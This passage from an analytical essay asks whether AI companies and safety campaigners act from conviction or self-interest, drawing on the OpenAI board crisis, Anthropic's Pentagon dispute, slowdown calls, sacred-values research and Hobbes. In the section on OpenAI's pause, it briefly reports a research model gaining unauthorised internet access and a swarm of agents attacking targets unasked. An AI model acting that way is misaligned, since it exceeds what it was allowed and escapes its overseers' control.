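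The directors gave way, and Altman returned less than a week after they had dismissed him. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had by then signed the employees' letter.

The outside directors' willingness to let such a valuable company collapse for the sake of its mission is weak evidence of strong conviction, because they had little of their own to lose and probably did not foresee the revolt. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information, including about the company's safety procedures.

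Self-interest explains the employees' letter quite well. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed. Some surely believed that Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, but even those who didn't had a financial reason to sign. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but, like the king in *Behemoth*, they needed people who would go along with their orders.

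### Shares, jobs and hunger strikes

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which risked shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI abandoned the policy and he kept the shares.

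He could not have counted on that when he refused. He later became a well-known forecaster of AI progress, but the chance of becoming well known would have been a poor reason to risk most of his savings. His refusal meets the test more clearly than anything an AI company has done.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation probably cost him too, though how much depends on what shares he left behind and what he does next.

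Other protesters have risked their health. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike for several weeks outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Two men began their own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to commit publicly to halting new frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health.

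Hunger strikers want publicity for their cause, so wanting it doesn't make the strike selfish. Of all the conduct described here, theirs comes closest to what Lloyd means by a transcendent interest. But all three men ended their strikes alive. They showed that they would risk their health, which Hobbes thought people would do for quite small things, but not that they were willing to die.

Violence can be hard to connect to a belief about AI, though it might look like stronger evidence of conviction. The Associated Press has linked six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to a small group that journalists call the Zizians, whose members combined fears about AI with radical views on veganism and gender. Prosecutors charged several of them with murder. One victim was a landlord in a dispute with members over rent, and another was a Border Patrol agent who had stopped two of them in a car, so neither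 killing seems to have been an attempt to stop anyone building AI. People in the rationalist community, where members had met, had publicly warned others about the group.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors after learning of a threat. Wired reported that the company connected the threat to a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a group that blocks the entrances of AI companies. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence and assaulted another member, and that it had alerted the police and the companies. It also reaffirmed its own commitment to non-violence. Its members could have practical as well as moral reasons for that commitment, since an attack would probably discredit them.

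### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic's contracts with the department had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department threatened to stop using Claude, to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove these limits, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

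Chief executive Dario Amodei knew about these threats when he refused. He listed all of them in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, and added that "these threats do not change our position". Fortune (2026) reports that the department had given him until the next day.

The department applied the label in March. This endangered a $200 million contract, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Other customers that worked for the Pentagon might also worry about using Claude and leave. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

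Anthropic could afford this better than most companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had recently passed $19 billion, up from roughly $14 billion a few weeks earlier. The Pentagon contract was worth about 1 percent of that. Suppose Amodei was certain that Anthropic would lose the contract and thought there was a one-in-five chance of losing another $3 billion. The expected loss would be about $800 million, or about 4 percent of annualized revenue.

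The courts have disagreed about the label, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had imposed under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's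 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Only one of Anthropic's two limits is clearly a matter of principle. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable to control them. He thinks such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

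Anthropic may have refused for commercial reasons, including its reputation. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. If the refusal brought in enough engineers and customers, it could pay for itself. Anthropic also had reason to fear blame if an unreliable weapon killed the wrong people, and it may have hoped that the Pentagon was bluffing. These motives could easily explain giving up $200 million, but they explain less convincingly why a company preparing to sell shares to the public would risk billions and a fight with its own government. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic acted on conviction, but not that it would ruin itself to do so.

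Amodei cites another sacrifice in the same statement, saying that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence of conviction because the cutoff also denied a useful product to companies in the country where some of Anthropic's competitors are based.

### Promises that competition weakened

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic abandoned a promise that might have cost it more to keep. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, drops this commitment. It also moves some of the strictest measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

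Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. An executive told *Time* more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Semafor).

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they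 also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report will not have the same effect if Anthropic releases the model anyway.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it introduced at reasonable cost. It added published risk reports and a promise to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. It will adopt stronger measures if others do too, or if it has a clear lead. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

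The payoff-based view predicts most of this. A company keeps promises that require little sacrifice, drops those that require a lot, and offers to be careful if its rivals will be. Anthropic could answer that it gave up the pledge out of conviction, because falling behind would leave the frontier to less careful developers and end its ability to do important safety research. That may be true, but if staying in the race always serves safety, ambition and conviction will point to the same choice in almost every case, which makes the conviction very hard to test. The dispute with the Pentagon is informative partly because ambition and conviction pointed to different choices there.

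OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return for investors. In 2019 it added a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit kept control and about 26 percent of the shares. OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit to give up control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

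Money explains this change well. A $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Altman and his colleagues can reply, as Anthropic does, that the mission requires enormous sums. The nonprofit did keep control, but state officials had the power to block the deal.

### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

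Eleven days is about 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. The company also had selfish reasons to stop. If a model had escaped its control and damaged other people's computers, OpenAI could have faced lawsuits and a public outcry. Amodei describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to. A second such incident would have embarrassed the company much more than the first.

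The pause supports neither account much more than the other. But it counts against the claim, common among developers, that no company can realistically stop alone. OpenAI did so for a short time and for a specific reason, though nobody has shown that it could do so for a year.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

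People risk little by signing a letter that their own bosses have signed, and they have a selfish reason to sign it. In the earlier example where haste reduced each developer's payoff by 3, both developers did better if both were cautious, but a developer that slowed down alone did worse. A selfish developer in that position would ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing until it happened.

The Next Web lists three things Anthropic did within nine days in June 2026. On June 1 it filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. On June 5 it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, which briefly made it the clear leader in publicly available AI.

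In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because of the incident with OpenAI's agents. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments then to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, but he did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in outside evaluators. Amodei added that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

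Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk quickly backed the call. Hassabis did too. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

These four men have quarrelled for years about who can be trusted with AI, so their agreement shows that rivals with different beliefs can support the same step. They may still care who wins, since even bitter enemies can gain from a treaty that stops them both. All four also say they take the danger seriously, so their agreement does not show that people of every creed could accept such a step. Support from a committed accelerationist would be more surprising.

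Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds every company equally preserves the leader's lead. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Amodei gave more detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also said the company had several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission.

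*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

The charge is plausible, because a rich company can pay for audits that a small one can't, and rules written around Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic least. But limits on the most advanced systems would bind the leading companies first, and Anthropic let evaluators in before any law required it. Altman and Musk would also have had little reason to support the September call if they thought it would only protect Anthropic's lead, unless they expected it to protect them all from newer competitors. The plan may benefit Anthropic, as Sacks says, and still reflect what its author believes.

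Companies risk little by supporting regulation while nobody expects it to pass, and Trump had dismissed calls for it. Its chances may soon improve. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill. If a bill comes close to passing, companies that called for a slowdown will have to decide whether to support it or lobby against it, and either choice will be better evidence of their convictions than their statements in September.

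In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

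An employee who thinks training should stop and still helps train the next model may be protecting a salary and shares. She may also think she can do more good by staying than by leaving her job to someone less worried. Coxon's resignation ruled out the selfish explanation for his conduct, which an anonymous remark to a reporter cannot do. The companies could provide similar evidence by withholding a model they could legally sell, for long enough that a rival overtook them.

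### The cases compared

| Case | Cost to those who acted | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Directors dismiss Altman | Board seats, probably not foreseen | Unclear |
| OpenAI employees demand his return | Little, and they protected their shares | Payoff-based |
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign | About $1.7 million at risk, which he kept | Ideological |
| Hunger strikes | Danger to health | Ideological, and the nearest to a transcendent interest |
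| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | A $200 million contract at risk, and possibly billions more | Ideological, though reputation explains part of it |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Some people's trust | Payoff-based, unless staying in the race serves safety |
| OpenAI changes its structure | Limits on investors' profits | Payoff-based |
| OpenAI pauses training | Eleven days | Either |
| Calls for a joint slowdown | Very little so far | Payoff-based |

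## Whether threats and payments move people with sacred values

Anthropic refused to change its terms knowing what the Pentagon was threatening. Lloyd's reading of Hobbes predicts such refusals wherever people rank a cause above their lives, but one refusal cannot show whether a bigger threat or a generous payment would have worked. Psychologists who study sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material goods, can vary the offer and see how the answers change. A sacred value need not be a transcendent interest in Lloyd's sense. For example, a woman might refuse to sell her grandmother's wedding ring at any price but hand it to a robber with a knife.

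### Peace deals with money attached

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, described hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises, but some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify them. The researchers counted this group, which included 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees, as holding a sacred value.

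Each participant responded to one version of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the settlers saw one of these:

- Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees, and each people has its own state.
- The terms are the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The terms are the same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

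As an economist would expect, the money made settlers who did not regard the land as sacred less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition to the deal. It had the opposite effect on settlers who did, and payments had the same effect on Palestinians with sacred values. In a second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, which also hardened the opposition of those with sacred values.

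The Palestinians' renunciation in the third version would have had no practical effect, because Israel would take in no refugees in any version, but it still softened opposition. Among settlers with a sacred value, symbolic concessions like this cut the odds of strong support for violence by three quarters. Among the students, an equivalent concession by Israel cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. If 20 percent of each group would otherwise have reacted so strongly, these reductions would leave about 6 percent of the settlers and 11 percent of the students. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would bring peace, so people were probably responding to the acknowledgement itself.

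A payoff-based model can explain the response to symbolic concessions by assigning a value to recognition. To explain the reaction to money, it must add a penalty for the insult of being offered payment, and these experiments provide evidence for that penalty. But Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence. Their participants disliked the compromises from the start, and none of them accepted a deal and then rejected it when money was added.

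Some leaders have talked in a similar way. In June 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said talks about the right of return could begin once Israel apologized for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said that if Hamas recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, "then we can deal." These remarks committed neither man to much, because each was asking the other side to go first. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders to compare their responses with those of their publics. This is a sensible check on the surveys, although a leader talking to a researcher isn't deciding anything either.

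### Iran's nuclear programme

People have fought over Jerusalem for thousands of years, so how they treat it might be a poor guide to how they treat a new technology. *Emerging sacred values*, a small study by Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), found that some Iranians already regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred, but it did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, then asked 1,418 Iranians online about energy and another 579 about weapons.

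Fourteen percent of participants said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy no matter how great the benefits of stopping, and 13 percent said the same about nuclear weapons. These figures are not estimates for the whole country. In the energy experiment, 83 percent of participants were men, three quarters had a degree, and 44 percent lived abroad.

The participants then judged a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. One group saw only the deal. A second group also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and a third read that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, those who saw a payment or a threat approved of the deal less and expected it to make Iranians angrier. Dehghani and colleagues combined the payment and threat groups because they found no significant difference between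 them. They also asked participants how misleading the deal seemed, and the answers did not explain the result.

These effects were modest. The drop in approval was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), on a test for change in only one direction. The result for anger was stronger (*p* = 0.01), but participants were predicting other people's anger rather than reporting their own.

Offers and threats did not backfire in the experiment on nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues suggest this is because Iran's leaders defend nuclear energy as a national right, while many of its clergy say using nuclear weapons is forbidden. Their explanation may be right, but only 75 participants held weapons sacred, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a direct comparison of the two experiments, the difference between energy and weapons was not statistically significant.

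The other participants' answers also fit poorly with the payoff-based view. Neither $40 billion nor the threat of sanctions made people without sacred values noticeably more supportive of the deal. They may have expected the government to keep the money, or doubted that a survey question about billions of dollars had much to do with them.

Looking beyond their survey, Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iran enriched more uranium as sanctions tightened. This does not show that the sanctions backfired, because foreign governments were tightening them in response to the enrichment. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agreement let it keep its nuclear energy programme, which the 14 percent had ruled out giving up. Pressure may therefore win limits on something people hold sacred even when it cannot make them give it up.

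### Values that yield to questions

Baron and Leshner (2000) doubted that "protected values", a term for much the same thing as sacred values, are as absolute as people say. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, they reported seven experiments with around 50 people each, many of them students.

In the first, an interviewer read out 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or dumping rubbish in a river. In 57 percent of their answers, participants said that no benefit could justify the act. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of one that could, and they succeeded about half the time. Most still kept their original answers, and on average about 10 percent of the "no benefit" answers changed. A later experiment found a larger effect. After participants had tried to think of exceptions to some of their values, the share of those values they called absolute fell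 from 48 to 34 percent, but it hardly changed among values they had not reconsidered.

In another experiment, 49 people imagined that they were government officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Depending on the case, the wheat might cut child malnutrition or lower the price of grain, and it might kill a few people or wipe out wild species. Some participants said that the wheat would be acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it would be unacceptable even then. Baron and Leshner counted both answers as protected values. The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

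| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who ranked avoiding the harm above everything else would have refused in every row. Those with protected values were much more cautious than the others, but many would still take a small enough risk. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held."

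They also warn that their results do not predict how people behave. Participants earned $3 for the wheat experiment and had little reason to care about the answer. Ginges and colleagues object that laboratory studies of sacred values rely mostly on American undergraduates and unrealistic scenarios. A settler who might lose his home, by contrast, has probably heard the arguments for giving up land and had years to answer them.

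The two sets of results are compatible, since Baron and Leshner did not offer people payment. They asked them to think of a good enough reason to compromise a value, and most of the reasons were of the same kind as the value at stake, such as sacrificing one species to save several. In another of their experiments, participants had to choose which of two government programmes to cut, having called both protected. In about two thirds of cases they saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when they read about a future threat to democracy, which they also value. People with sacred values seem readier to weigh them against each other than against money.

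### Fighters who put a cause before their families

None of these surveys asked people to risk their lives. *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez et al., 2017) reports interviews from early 2016 with 56 people who had fought the Islamic State at the Iraqi village of Kudilah. They were Kurdish regional troops (Peshmerga), Kurds in the Iraqi army, and Sunni Arab militiamen. Just over half had been wounded in battle.

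Each fighter saw a screen with circles that stood for himself, a group he belonged to, and a value he held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan. The researchers told him the group and the value might conflict, and asked him to drag his own circle to one of them. Fifty-nine percent of the fighters chose at least one value over their families. In an online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 percent chose the group, which for most of them was their family.

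In both countries, people who put the value above their family said they would sacrifice more for it. Researchers asked the Iraqi fighters whether they would die, let their families suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The average Peshmerga fighter was willing to do between two and three of the five. Some of these fighters would let their children suffer for a country that did not yet exist, even though Lloyd's list of transcendent interests includes a parent's love for a child.

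This is good evidence that people with transcendent interests exist, because the fighters had already risked death for what they said they valued. Gómez and colleagues also report that more than half of the roughly 90 Islamic State fighters in the battle died, including over a dozen suicide attackers. One of their opponents said that they "don't retreat even if the battle is lost". If he was right, making a rebellion hopeless may not discourage such people, though Hobbes and Lloyd expected it to.

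Gómez and colleagues also asked the fighters to rate each side's physical strength (troops and weapons) and spiritual strength (courage and conviction). Fighters who thought their own side had the greater conviction were willing to sacrifice more, but their view of the balance of troops and weapons made no reliable difference. Tossell and colleagues (2022), in *Spiritual over physical formidability*, extended this work to 3,285 people in 11 studies and found a similar link between a person's own conviction and willingness to fight. The direction of the link is uncertain, because deciding to die for a cause may lead someone to believe that their side is more committed.

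These studies did not test whether offers or threats changed anyone's mind. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of this line of research, argues that trying to buy off or punish committed extremists "could well backfire". The evidence seems to support "could" but nothing stronger. Scott Atran also worked on the Israeli, Palestinian, Iranian and Iraqi studies, so tests by teams with no connection to him would be especially valuable.

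### How wars over religious claims end

If believers refuse to bargain, wars over religion should seldom end in a settlement. Svensson (2007), in *Fighting with Faith*, examined every pair of a government and a rebel group in the civil wars of 1989 to 2003. Pairs in which either side had made explicitly religious demands were significantly less likely to reach a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference, which supports Lloyd's emphasis on what people think their faith requires. Not every later analysis has found that religion affects how wars end.

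Secular rebels seldom settle either. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter found that only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Regardless of the parties' ideology, talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms. They usually failed when none did. Outside powers may have preferred to guarantee agreements that were likely to last anyway. Even so, the finding suggests that many wars continue because neither side trusts the other to keep its word, which is Powell's explanation. The United States and China could not easily find an outside power to enforce a treaty on AI.

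More recent work has concentrated on rebels with Islamist aims. *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (Nilsson and Svensson 2021) found that wars involving these rebels were less likely to end than other wars and more likely to start again. But its explanation fits game theory, because it says that both sides may get help from abroad and neither can tell how much, so they find it hard to judge who would win.

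A report on a Swedish research project, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, similarly concludes that religion is rarely the main issue in peace talks, and that the talks are difficult more because of governments' counter-terrorism policies and the rebels' links to networks such as al-Qaeda. It also identifies 14 armed Islamist groups that formed political parties as part of a move to peaceful politics.

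Governments fighting religious rebels may be the ones who refuse to talk. An article in E-International Relations cites President Obama, who said in 2014 that there could be "no negotiation" with the Islamic State, and President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who undermined a 1976 agreement with Muslim rebels by setting up his own regional government and choosing its leaders. A war can therefore continue because one side believes the other is fanatical, whether or not it is. Similarly, an American official who thought China would never stop pursuing superintelligence might not offer it terms.

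Nilsson and Svensson report in *What We Know* that, among pairs of governments and rebels at war, the share fighting over a religious claim rose from 3 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in 2015. They mention full peace agreements with Islamist movements in the Philippines and Tajikistan, but say that nobody knows yet whether religious claims can be negotiated in general.

### From survey answers to decisions about AI

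None of these experiments was about AI, though the Iranian study comes closest. It suggests that a minority can come to regard a technology as sacred within a few decades, especially when leaders present it as a matter of national dignity. But the participants lost nothing by rejecting an imaginary $40 billion. An executive who turns down real compensation for pausing a project has to justify the decision to investors, and a minister who turns down a treaty has to find the money to keep competing.

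Governments have been less rigid than the believers in the surveys. The Chinese government took offence at Lutnick's remark about addiction to American chips, much as a settler might take offence at being offered money for his land, but it allowed limited purchases a year later.

People within a company also have different motives. Suppose a government offers to pay a company to stop training new models for a year, and 140 of the company's 1,000 engineers believe nothing could justify stopping. The company may well accept, and most of the engineers may be content to work on something else. The other 140 could leave and continue elsewhere if they could get enough chips. The payment would then slow the company but might not slow the race by as much. The offer could fail altogether if the chief executive shared the 140 engineers' belief.

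How much a small group of believers matters may therefore depend on where they work. In Iran, participants who held the nuclear programme sacred felt closer to the regime than other participants did. If AI developers are similar, the people with the most influence over the race may be the hardest to buy off. An offer to share the profits, as under a Windfall Clause, might even offend them.

Researchers could test this by adapting the Iranian questions for AI engineers, executives and officials. They would first ask whether the participant's company or country should stop building more capable models, and whether any benefit could justify stopping. They would instead ask safety advocates whether any benefit could justify continuing. Participants would then judge an agreement under which every leading developer paused for two years, with inspectors checking compliance. One group would see only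 the agreement, another would see it with compensation, and a third with a threat of heavy fines for refusing.

The study would need about 2,100 participants if 14 percent of them held sacred values. The effect on predicted anger in Iran was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 100 people with sacred values in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. A survey as large as the one Anthropic ran among its own staff would yield only about 60 per group.

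A second part could use real money. Researchers could offer some participants $50 and others $500 for permission to donate $1,000 to a campaign against each participant's position on AI. More people should accept at $500 than at $50 if payoffs explain their choices, and fewer should if money backfires. The researchers could then repeat the offer with only a one-in-100 chance that the donation would go ahead. Someone who refused $500 when the donation was certain but accepted it when the chance was small would have a strong but not absolute conviction.

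## How a conflict of convictions might be settled

Payments and threats can make people who hold sacred values less willing to compromise, so a lasting settlement may have to start from those values. Hobbes tried this with the Christians of his day, using a method Lloyd calls redescription. Redescription keeps a believer's commitment in place but changes her understanding of what that commitment requires.

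### Arguing from what people already believe

Lloyd complained to Marshall that people who disagree about values often talk past each other. One person says abortion should be illegal because the Bible forbids killing the innocent, and another replies that women need control over reproduction to be equal. Neither has given the other a reason she cares about. A follower of Hobbes would instead answer the first person from the Bible, and might try to show that it does not regard a fetus as a person.

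The aim is to give each person a sufficient reason to keep the peace, meaning one she does not think her other reasons override. The reason can differ from person to person. A mother may obey the sovereign to keep her children safe. Her neighbour may obey because she wants others to accept a judge's rulings and thinks it only fair to accept them herself. A third may obey because she thinks God commands it. Lloyd, whom Venezia quotes, says Hobbes hoped this "confluence" of reasons would move "most of the people most of the time".

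Suppose the argument from safety persuades 70 percent of subjects, the moral argument 50 percent and the religious argument 40 percent. If the arguments work independently, 9 percent (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6) remain unpersuaded. But the people who care least about safety may also belong to a church that preaches rebellion, and the unpersuaded group would then be larger and better organized.

Hobbes relied on teaching to make the result last. He compared the minds of common people to clean paper, on which the state could print anything unless someone else had already written there. He wanted the universities, which trained the preachers, to teach obedience, preferably using *Leviathan* as the text.

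### The case from Scripture

In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of What Is Necessary for a Man's Reception Into the Kingdom of Heaven*, Hobbes writes that the most frequent pretext for civil war in Christian countries is the difficulty of obeying both God and man when their commands conflict. He concedes at once that anyone who knows a command comes from God must obey it, even against her king. He therefore has to show that the two commands never really conflict, and he argues as follows:

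- Salvation requires only faith in Christ and obedience to God's laws.
- The only belief that faith requires is that Jesus is the Christ. Hobbes argues that the Gospel writers wrote to establish this one article, and that the thief who died beside Jesus professed no other.
- God's laws are the laws of nature, which tell people to keep their agreements, including the agreement to obey their sovereign. Nobody obeys perfectly, so God accepts a sincere effort.
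- A Christian king permits the one necessary belief, so his subjects can safely obey him even if he is wrong about other doctrines.
- A king of another religion cannot take the belief away, because faith is inward and invisible.

The last step looks weak if the king orders a Christian to deny her faith aloud. Hobbes replies with the story of Naaman, a Syrian commander in the Old Testament who believed in the God of Israel but had to bow in an idol's temple beside his king. The prophet Elisha told him to go in peace. Hobbes concludes that acts a subject performs unwillingly, to obey the law, are "the actions of the sovereign, and not of the subject".

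Lloyd (2013), in *Hobbes Today*, calls this a hierarchy of responsibility. She compares it to parents telling their children to obey the babysitter. If the babysitter gives a bad order, he is to blame, not the children who obey it. A believer who accepts this no longer risks her soul by obeying a mistaken king, but may risk it by rebelling.

The argument is ingenious, but it assumes much of what the rebels denied. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says even a dull reader can see that a Christian ruler holds spiritual as well as worldly authority, but a Catholic who thought the pope held spiritual authority would disagree. Many Protestants also disliked Hobbes's theology, and the University of Oxford burned *Leviathan* in 1683.

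### Objections to the remedy

Hobbes's remedy gives the state great power over what people may teach. In a passage that *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* quotes, Lloyd says Hobbes wanted to bring his audience to "a single comprehensive doctrine" and then enforce it with the full power of the state. The post calls this clearly illiberal. In the interview, Lloyd describes a more modest goal, in which people keep their different beliefs and agree only to accept an arbiter's decisions. A state could pursue that goal with less censorship, although Hobbes would still have banned teaching that the arbiter had no authority.

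Maryam Qudrat, in a chapter of *Hobbes Today*, argues that doctrinal education defeats itself because people who have learned only to follow will also follow the next charismatic leader, so the state cannot control whom they are loyal to. Her example is Afghanistan, where the Taliban taught one version of religious duty but, she argues, won no principled commitment. She favors independent universities that teach people to examine religious claims. The example is less clear than she suggests, since a foreign invasion brought down the Taliban in 2001 and they returned to power in 2021.

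Qudrat also shows that redescription can be used to start wars. When the Mongols advanced on Egypt in the Middle Ages, many Muslims thought they could not wage jihad against them because the Mongol rulers had converted to Islam. The scholar Ibn Taymiyya argued that these rulers had abandoned the faith by keeping some of their tribal law, and so were legitimate targets. An AI company can similarly tell employees who joined to make AI safe that safety requires the company to stay ahead. This may be true, but it makes their concern for safety a reason to compete rather than to be cautious.

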